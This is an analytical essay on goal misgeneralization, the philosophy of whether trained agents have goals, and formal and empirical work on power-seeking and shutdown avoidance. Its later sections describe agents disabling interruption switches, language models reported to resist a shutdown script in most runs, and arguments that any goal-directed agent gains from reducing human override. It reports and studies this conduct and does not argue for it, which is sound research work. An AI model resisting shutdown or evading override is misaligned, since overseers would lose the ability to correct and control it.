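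The model was clearly drawn to the key, but it is less clear why. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model might have been aiming only for the goal and picked up the key in case it was needed. Telling the model that the grid has no door would remove that reason. Varying the length of the detour would then show whether it affects the remaining attraction to the key.

Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by making the outcome of an action worthless, a test called outcome devaluation. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unappealing while the lever is out of reach, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers no food, so the rat cannot learn anything new from the result. A rat that was pressing to get the food presses less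 from the start, while one that was pressing out of habit carries on as before, as rats often do after long training.

Networks like the maze agent have no appetite to satisfy, and a frozen policy cannot learn that an outcome has lost its value, so experimenters would have to resume training briefly. The keys-and-chests game would suit this test because collecting keys can stand in for pressing the lever. Experimenters could place the agent in small rooms with chests but no loose keys, give it keys to carry, and penalise it for opening chests. They would then freeze the network again and return the agent to ordinary mazes. An agent that collected keys only to open chests should now leave them alone, even though no one penalised it for collecting them. An agent that follows a rule of approaching keys, or one that values keys for themselves, should go on collecting them. A visible key behind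 a wall could then help to distinguish those two.

The agent might also stop collecting keys because the extra training disrupted the network in general. As a control, the experimenters could train a copy of the agent for the same time with a penalty for touching an unrelated object. If the copy still collects keys and the original does not, the more likely explanation is that the chests lost their value. No one appears to have published a devaluation test on any of these game-playing agents.

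The test should be easier with a language model, because new information in the prompt can make an outcome worthless without changing any weights. Halfway through a grid, an experimenter could tell Arghal and colleagues' model that the goal square has become a trap, but a trained reaction to the word "trap" might be enough to turn it away. A better prompt would state a general rule, such as that landing on any square in an even-numbered column now loses the game, and leave the model to infer that the goal is in one of those columns.

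## Is there a fact about which goal such an agent has?

Experimenters who use behavioural tests to identify an agent's goal assume that any goal it has is definite. Some philosophers doubt this even about animals, and their standard example is a frog.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at flies and at other small, dark things that move past its eyes. Where frogs evolved, most such things were flies. In *Against Darwinism*, Jerry Fodor asks whether the frog is targeting flies or small black dots. Fodor argues that natural selection can't have settled this, because a frog that targets dots catches exactly as many flies as one that targets flies. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the target could equally be "a fly or a pellet", or any other either-or description that covers the same things in the frog's past.

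Fodor contrasts natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but she selects for price, because that is her aim. If buyers began to prefer zinnias with short roots, she would breed those. Natural selection has no aims, so Fodor thinks there is no fact about which of two coinciding traits it selected for.

The CoinRun agent is in the frog's position, because the coin and the right-hand end of the level always coincided in training. Its designers, like the grandmother, did have something in mind, and rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. But suppose a second designer gave it the same 10 points at the same moment for reaching the end wall. Starting from the same random seed, the training algorithm would receive the same pictures and rewards, and would produce a network with the same weights. The designers'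 intentions therefore can't affect what the agent does when someone moves the coin.

Fodor was arguing about the frog's evolutionary past, whereas an experimenter can separate the two features and observe what happens. But philosophers can agree about what the frog does and still disagree about what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes several answers that rely on biological function. Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's visual state represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when food was there. Karen Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes can't detect nutrition and evolution can't have selected them for a sensitivity they never had. A frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

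On Millikan's approach, whatever guides the first designer's CoinRun agent would be about coins, and whatever guides the second designer's agent would be about walls, even though the two networks are identical and will always behave identically. This is a strange result, but defenders of such theories generally accept that physical duplicates can represent different things if their histories differ. That may be reasonable for a theory of meaning, but it does not help predict where the agent will go.

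An imaginary case from Paul Pietroski, also in the encyclopedia, resembles a goal misgeneralization experiment. Creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that lets them see red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, their visual state represents an absence of predators. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would eagerly join them. Langosco and colleagues' concept of a behavioural objective supports Pietroski's view, since it depends on what the agent does in the test and not on what made its behaviour successful in training.

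### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, distinguish two views of goals. According to goal realism, a goal exists inside the system and explains its behaviour, while according to goal reductionism, talk of goals is "just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On this second view, the system learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and it may or may not be useful to summarise them as a goal.

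They drew this distinction during the dispute over counting possible goals, because such counts make more sense if training first selects a goal and the goal then produces the behaviour. Belrose later called the attack on realism "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers unconvinced by their main objection to counting.

Belrose and Pope attack a strong kind of realism. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming AI they criticise, describes it as the view that an agent has a "goal slot" separate from its "goal-achieving engine". If someone put a new goal in the slot, the engine would immediately pursue it with all its existing skill. They give three main arguments against expecting or relying on this.

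**Separable goals are inefficient.** An engine that can serve any goal has to learn and keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. A maze-solver that only ever looks for cheese doesn't need the extra information and can use the shortcuts. Belrose and Pope note that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules.

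John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that training a system as a whole doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts. Evolution shaped whole organisms, and they are very modular.

The maze agent provides some evidence for both sides. Mini and colleagues edited the network's representation of the cheese's location, which is a little like changing the contents of a goal slot. But the edits became unreliable away from the mouse's usual route, so the part of the network that pursues the goal seems to have specialised in its training task. The edits also changed only a location, whereas a full goal slot would let an experimenter replace "reach the cheese" with "stay away from the cheese". Nobody has shown that this network has such a slot.

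**An inner objective need not govern behaviour.** Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. The system has an explicit objective and searches for plans that satisfy it, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model proposes.

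Suppose the classifier gives its lowest estimate to an absurd plan, in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Suppose also that the language model proposes this plan once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of N proposals is this plan is then 1 − 0.999^N.

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing endless cleaning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

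Every row has the same objective, but the first system nearly always chooses an ordinary operation and the last almost never does. Belrose and Pope conclude that even a very powerful search need not pursue the inner objective coherently in the outside world.

A realist could answer that the system does pursue a goal, a low score from the classifier, and does so more successfully as N grows. The mistake was to call the goal "avoiding lawsuits". Wentworth similarly took the example to show that an internal goal may not correspond neatly to anything in the environment, though he expected learning to make the two roughly match. On this reading, the example shows that people can easily mislabel an inner objective, but not that the objective is irrelevant.

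The CoinRun agent's internal evaluation also didn't match its behaviour, since its critic rated the end wall highly but its actor walked through it. Langosco and colleagues also tested the network in which Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature that raised the critic's estimate. It ran past displaced coins, just as their own agent did. But in both networks the critic has no part in choosing moves after training, while the hospital's classifier chooses every plan. These results are a reason not to infer an agent's goal from any internal signal that looks like approval, but they provide little evidence about objectives that do control a search.

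**Selection does not determine precise contents.** Fodor took the frog to show that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in rejecting the assumption that the frog has a precise inner goal. In their view, representations are always fuzzy, and evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They see no further practical question about whether such a system has the right goal.

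Goal misgeneralization is a problem for that last step. The CoinRun agent behaved well in every kind of level it was likely to see in training, but often ignored the coin once it was moved. If "likely to encounter" includes everything the system will meet after training, Belrose and Pope's conclusion holds, but training can't guarantee the good behavior it depends on. If it includes only the training distribution, the experiments contradict the conclusion.

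Fuzzy goal contents don't seem to be the main difficulty in these experiments either. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents responded to brightness in the image's green channel, a fairly precise target, though few people would have thought of it.

### The intentional stance

The first write-up of the CoinRun experiments, in 2021, explained a behavioural objective as a goal under the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes this stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This informal definition avoided goal realism. The researchers chose it because a formal one was beyond the scope of their project.

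Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views about beliefs that also apply to goals. Realists think having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an objective internal fact that an observer can guess at. On the opposing view, which Dennett reluctantly calls interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent.

Belrose and Pope count Dennett among the philosophers sympathetic to reductionism, but he did not think that every interpretation was acceptable. In a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, he compares a human who predicts people's behaviour from their beliefs and desires with a Martian who tracks every physical movement. The human's success would look miraculous to anyone who didn't know about beliefs and desires. Dennett concludes that these patterns in human affairs "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

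In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a center of gravity but, unlike a center of gravity, is not useful in science. "Reaching the end of the level" was a useful description of the CoinRun agent while the level's walls were solid. Once the end wall was permeable, that description gave the wrong prediction and "moving right" gave the correct one. The 2021 write-up had used both descriptions of the same agent. Under the intentional stance, both are acceptable as long as they predict equally well, and when they don't, there is a reason to drop the one that predicts worse.

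*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and there may be no single chemical or physiological mechanism that covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food then captures something these behaviours have in common that a mechanical description would miss. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

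The CoinRun agent probably doesn't meet it either, since a tendency to move right and some skill at clearing obstacles would account for most of its behaviour. The maze mouse is more likely to meet it, because it reaches cheese by going up, down, left or right through mazes it has never seen. But Mini and colleagues found a small group of channels that track the cheese, and if one mechanism explained all the cheese-seeking, the mouse would fail the condition. A goal realist would draw the opposite conclusion, because that mechanism might be the goal.

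Rajcic and Søgaard reject the search for an objective measure. They argue that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a particular model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. To show that goals are hard to find inside a network, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and used a second classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

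This result is weak evidence about the agents in the misgeneralization experiments. Sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense at issue, and goals are difficult to find in raw weights. Mini and colleagues found the maze agent's marker of the cheese's location in its activations, not in its weights.

### Does the dispute change any prediction?

Wentworth thought that Belrose and Pope's overall conclusion about goals was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, although he considered most of their arguments too confused to support it. He also pointed out that a reductionist could reduce goals to an internal mechanism rather than to behaviour, as biologists reduce heredity to DNA. Belrose and Pope address this in a footnote, arguing that an agent's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation, and that a difference with no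 effect on behaviour in any situation would have no practical consequences.

This principle makes the difference between the two designers' identical networks empty, but it doesn't make every question about an agent's goal empty. A level with a long detour to the left would distinguish a goal of being far right from a mere preference for moving right. A reductionist therefore has to accept that there is a fact about which description fits the CoinRun agent better, even though nobody has run that test.

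Wentworth also compared the reductionist position to behaviourism, which psychologists had abandoned for good reasons. One of the essay's authors replied that the case for behaviourism is much stronger in AI, because the equations of reinforcement learning directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. That is true of the actions the agent takes in training. But the same weights produce its actions everywhere, so these updates also change what it would do in situations it has never met. Those changes depend on what the network has learned to detect and compute, so anyone predicting behaviour outside training has to consider the network's internals as well as its past rewards.

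Belrose and Pope partly acknowledge this. They predict an AI's goals from the behaviour its training data illustrate, and they list as an open question which patterns will have more influence in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun training levels illustrated both getting the coin and going right. The method identifies these two candidates, but predicting which will have more influence requires knowing something more, such as the network's built-in biases.

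Other commenters on the essay argued that goals don't need to be fundamental to be useful in prediction. One compared them to nuclear explosions. No exact number of splitting atoms makes an explosion, but explosions still happen, and the concept helps people predict their effects. Another argued that AI systems may robustly pursue goals even if strong goal realism is false, partly because people will deliberately build systems that do. One co-author replied that they had not meant to deny that goals would describe some AI systems well. Both sides now accept that some systems will behave as if they had goals, which leaves much less to disagree about.

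The two views still suggest different results when someone corrects an agent. If a CoinRun agent had a goal slot, replacing "go right" with "get the coin" should change its behaviour in every kind of level at once. If it had a collection of context-dependent heuristics, the correction might change its behaviour only in levels like those in which it was corrected. An experimenter could retrain the agent with displaced coins only in levels without saws, then test it in levels with saws. If the agent went back to running past coins whenever saws were present, that would be evidence against a goal slot. If it went to the coins in those levels too, the result would be less informative, because a single heuristic for approaching coins could produce the same behaviour.

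Mishra and colleagues' experiment on language models comes close to such a test. After retraining on mathematics questions with varied answer positions, two runs of one model still usually chose option A on general-knowledge questions. This favours the reductionist picture for that habit in that model. The Sokoban agent is harder for the reductionist to explain. Bush and colleagues edited its internal plans and it followed the edited plans, so in that network something internal comes before the behaviour and explains it. But they changed only a route and did not test whether the agent would use its planning skill for a different goal. TurnTrout complains that people make highly specific claims about the internal structure of future AI from tiny amounts of evidence. The same complaint would apply to anyone who generalised from either of these results to all trained networks.

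## What do the two readings imply for predictions of power-seeking?

Predictions of power-seeking depend heavily on whether an agent has learned a goal or only a set of rules. Power-seeking means gathering resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. These help achieve almost any outcome, so an agent with a goal over world states has a reason to pursue them. A preference for moving right, or a rule triggered by the sight of a wall, gives an agent no such reason. Several researchers have made the argument about goals precise, and we can tell from their assumptions how much of it applies to agents that misgeneralize.

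### What the power-seeking theorem counts

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known formal result on power-seeking. Its lead author, Alex Turner, later supervised the maze study. The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and reward functions that assign a number to each state. If staying on gives the agent a copy of every option that shutdown gives it, plus others, then most reward functions make it optimal to stay on.

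Suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or one of three rooms, where it can stay forever. To maximize its long-run average reward, it should go to whichever of the four places has the highest reward and stay there. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways, and the shutdown state gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or 75%, avoiding shutdown is optimal. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

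Turner and colleagues base their claim about "most" reward functions on a count of the ways to reassign any given reward function's values among the states. The count gives a probability only if every assignment is equally likely, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also prove the result only for optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have in complex environments.

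### Rewards for moves and for whole histories

The count varies with what the reward can depend on. Suppose the agent first chooses between shutting down and staying on, then makes two moves, each left or right along a row of squares. After shutdown, these moves have no effect.

| What the reward can depend on | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after staying on | Share of assignments that favour staying on |
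|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything the agent sees | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Everything the agent sees and every move it makes | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

Two moves can lead to three different squares by four different paths, so staying on has a bigger advantage when the reward can depend on the whole path than when it can depend only on the final square. With 20 moves, there are 21 possible final squares and about a million paths. The advantage disappears when the reward can also depend on the moves themselves, because a reward function can then reward a particular sequence of moves that have no effect after shutdown as easily as it can reward a path along the squares.

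This last result depends on how we model shutdown. The table assumes that the agent keeps issuing moves after shutdown, but that they do nothing. If shutdown stops the moves too, only one history follows it, and the share in the last row goes back up to 4/5. An agent that wanted to make as many right moves as possible over its lifetime would then have a reason to stay on. A preference for moving right fails to create this incentive only if the agent chooses each move without counting the moves it could make later. So for predictions about shutdown, whether the CoinRun agent compares futures at all matters more than whether it favours a place or an action.

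### Goals compatible with training

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers all reward functions, but training rules some of them out. Krakovna and Kramar asked whether the result still holds for those that remain. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function over states for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in the states it visited during training. These functions can assign any reward to unvisited states.

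They then put the agent in an unvisited state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unvisited states. The agent receives the reward for shutdown, r_off, once. It can return repeatedly to some other state, with reward r_room, and V is the discounted number of visits it can expect to make there. For a room ten steps away in which the agent can stay, with a discount of 0.99, V is 0.99^9 / 0.01, or about 91. The argument goes as follows:

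1. If shutdown is optimal, r_off must be at least V × r_room. Since V is greater than 1, r_off is greater than r_room.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect r_off about 91 times by staying on, or r_room once by shutting down, so it stays on.
3. The agent never visited either state in training, so the swapped reward function is also in the training-compatible set.

If there are n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is about 95% for 20 rooms.

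Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a prediction by assuming that training picks a goal at random from the set. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents generalise from what they have learned. A person who has learned not to steal applies this to an unattended albino snake, even the first time they come across one. The many other things one could do with a snake don't make them more likely to steal it.

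CoinRun, one of Krakovna and Kramar's examples, supports this objection, as it supported Davis's similar objection to counting arguments. Under Krakovna and Kramar's definition, the compatible set includes goals that assign the highest reward to an arbitrary crate or ledge in levels where the coin has been moved. If training picked goals at random from this set, agents trained with different seeds would head for different places, but they consistently ran to the end of the level.

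However, an agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown even if its goal is not chosen at random. Suppose an agent really has learned the goal of being at the end of the level and carries it over to new levels. Being shut down on the way would stop it from getting there, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown, and this argument does not depend on counting goals.

The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. In Brown and Young's mazes, reaching the object gives a reward of +1 and every other move gives −0.1. If the object were more than 12 moves away and an off switch were one move away, an agent that maximised reward without discounting would walk to the off switch, because its total reward would be higher than if it walked to the object.

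The most doubtful assumption for these agents is that they learn a goal at all. The training-compatible set contains only rewards for states, so it excludes a mere tendency to move right. A reward for being further right would explain the same moves in training, but an agent that maximised it would compare shutdown with staying on, unlike an agent that merely tends to move right.

### A switch on the way to the end

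Consider an agent ten steps from the right-hand end of a level. If it goes straight there, it has a 50% chance of being switched off on the way. It can disable the switch by making a detour that adds four steps. If it values being at the end at 1 and discounts by 0.99 per step, it compares

0.5 × 0.99^10 ≈ 0.45 with 0.99^14 ≈ 0.87,

and takes the detour. The result isn't sensitive to the numbers. A four-step detour is worth making whenever the chance of shutdown is above about 4%, and at a 50% chance even a detour of 68 steps is worth making.

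The table also includes three other agents. For the agent that counts right moves, the switch is halfway along the route, the detour contains no net movement to the right, and the agent stops at the end.

| What steers the agent | Value of going straight | Value of the detour | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of being at the end | 0.45 | 0.87 | Takes the detour |
| Goal of making as many right moves as possible | 7.23 | 9.19 | Takes the detour |
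| Preference for moving right, one move at a time | No comparison | No comparison | Goes straight |
| Rule of approaching buttons, learned in training | No comparison | No comparison | Takes the detour |

The example assumes that the agent knows about the switch, roughly how likely it is to operate, and that the detour disables it. The agent must also understand that shutdown would stop it from reaching the end, be able to make the detour, and care about nothing that counts against disabling the switch. An agent that had the goal of reaching the end but lacked this knowledge would go straight, just like the agent that prefers moving right.

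The standard CoinRun agent never encountered a switch in training, so if we simply added one to the game, it would be an unfamiliar pattern of pixels to the agent's network. If the agent ran straight past the switch, we would learn nothing about whether it had a goal.

### From a wrong goal to resisting human override

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) uses misgeneralization as a step in a general argument about human override. Let X* be how fully an agent expects to achieve its goal if nobody intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve X* − vL, so it would gain from a lower v whatever its goal is. In the switch example, X* and L are both about 0.90 and v is 0.5, so the agent's expected achievement is about 0.45.

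Clark treats goals that require human welfare differently, because an agent with such a goal could not achieve it if it got rid of humanity, although it might still gain by manipulating the few people who can override it. Misgeneralization could remove this protection. If designers intend the agent to care about welfare but it learns to maximise a count of smiles, its goal does not require anyone to be well. Clark cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues as evidence for this step.

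The experiments show that a correct reward can produce an agent whose behaviour follows a proxy. But neither the proxies nor the intended objectives, which involved things like coins and chests, required human welfare, so none of these agents failed to learn a concern for human welfare that training was meant to instil. The closest case is InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, but a faulty reward may explain it instead of goal misgeneralization.

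The experiments also give little support to the claim that the resulting agent would want to avoid being overridden. Clark calls an agent goal-directed if its behaviour is close to what would maximise some function. But a goal that fits an agent's behaviour in levels without an off switch may no longer fit once someone adds one, just as "reach the end of the level" stopped fitting the CoinRun agent's behaviour at the permeable wall.

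Clark's argument also requires the agent to expect no benefit from being corrected, either as information about its goal or as a remedy for its mistakes. A maze network that has no representation of an overseer meets this condition, but it also doesn't predict any loss from intervention. Clark similarly concedes that none of the agents that exploited flaws in their rewards modelled its overseer.

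More capable systems can at least follow the reasoning. Clark gave eight language models the premises, including a fixed goal and a standing human override, and asked what followed. Six concluded in most of their attempts that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective, whatever its goal. This shows that such models can make the comparison in the switch example once someone stipulates the goal, but, as Clark says, it doesn't show what goals any deployed system has.

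*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether an agent with an incentive to seek power would act on it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad cares about other things too. An agent with several goals may similarly pass up power that would serve one of them. Thorstad discusses the agents that collected too many keys and cleared forests, and concludes that no known case "comes close" to the misgeneralization that a catastrophe would require.

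That seems right about the known cases. Thorstad's reason for expecting capable systems to do better is weaker. It rests partly on the fact that a language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. But Mishra and colleagues' models often worked out the right answer and then chose option A anyway, so a model's explanation does not reliably predict what it will do. Thorstad also accepts that the key-collecting agent had an intrinsic goal of collecting keys, which the experiment does not establish.

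### Rules that preserve options

An agent without a goal can still behave as if it sought power. The agents that gathered surplus keys and shields may have followed only a rule to approach them. If training on many tasks rewarded a system for acquiring money or computer access, the system might similarly learn a habit of acquiring them wherever it could.

Avoiding shutdown can also be a habit. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an environment very like the switch example. The agent's route to its goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ends, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and the route by the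 button takes 12. The direct route therefore scores 42 or −100 with equal probability, an average of −29, while the route by the button scores 38.

An agent trained there will sometimes step on the button by chance and then get more reward. Training strengthens the moves that led to the button, whether or not the network represents the interruption. Leike and colleagues note that policy-gradient algorithms, which include PPO, do not generally prevent agents from learning to avoid interruptions. The CoinRun agent learned to dodge saws in much the same way, because it couldn't get the coin if it died.

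*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier theorem to many kinds of decision-making besides optimal choice. The extension applies when changing some setting, such as the reward used in training, can redirect the agent to other outcomes. If moving the reward from room to room produces agents that go to each of those rooms, most of the agents will stay switched on, whether they plan or follow rules. The result covers a training procedure across many possible rewards, so we can't use it to predict whether one particular network would resist shutdown.

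Rules and goals still lead to different predictions about means that the agent did not encounter in training. An agent that has learned to step on a button will probably do nothing about an off switch that works by radio, whereas an agent that plans toward a goal may find a way to block the signal. Broader training will produce rules that cover more means, so this difference will matter less in practice.

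A rule-driven agent can also do harm without seeking power, as the tree-chopping agent may have done. It would not plan to prevent its shutdown, but it might ignore a request to stop if it had never learned to respond to one. People could still shut it down if they noticed the problem in time.

### Has such an agent ever had a chance to avoid shutdown?

No one appears to have published a test in which an agent known to misgeneralize could avoid being shut down. Leike and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same environment, so disabling the interruption helped earn reward. The same is true of recent gridworld experiments by Cullen and colleagues, which Thorstad describes. In these, the agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that postpones shutdown. Cullen and colleagues wanted to train agents with no preference between longer and shorter episodes, and largely succeeded.

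Language models are easier to test because an experimenter can tell them about the switch. Thorstad reviews a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, managed to keep working in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

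A model whose main goal was to finish the problems would lose just as much by complying with a clear instruction as with a vague one. The effect of clearer instructions suggests that the models were mostly trying to do what the prompt asked, or had a habit of continuing tasks that an explicit instruction could override. Neither explanation requires misgeneralization, and the study did not identify a proxy that the models had learned to follow.

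*ShutdownMod* (2026) makes shutdown tests easier to set up by offering a way to turn any trajectory, meaning a record of an agent's steps, into a shutdown evaluation. To connect such tests with goal misgeneralization, experimenters would first have to train a model that follows a known proxy, without ever rewarding it for avoiding shutdown. They could then describe a shutdown switch in the prompt and offer the model a way to disable it that requires giving something up. If the model disabled the switch only when shutdown would keep it from pursuing the proxy, that would be evidence of a goal. If it never disabled the switch, the experimenters would still have to check that it had understood what the switch does.
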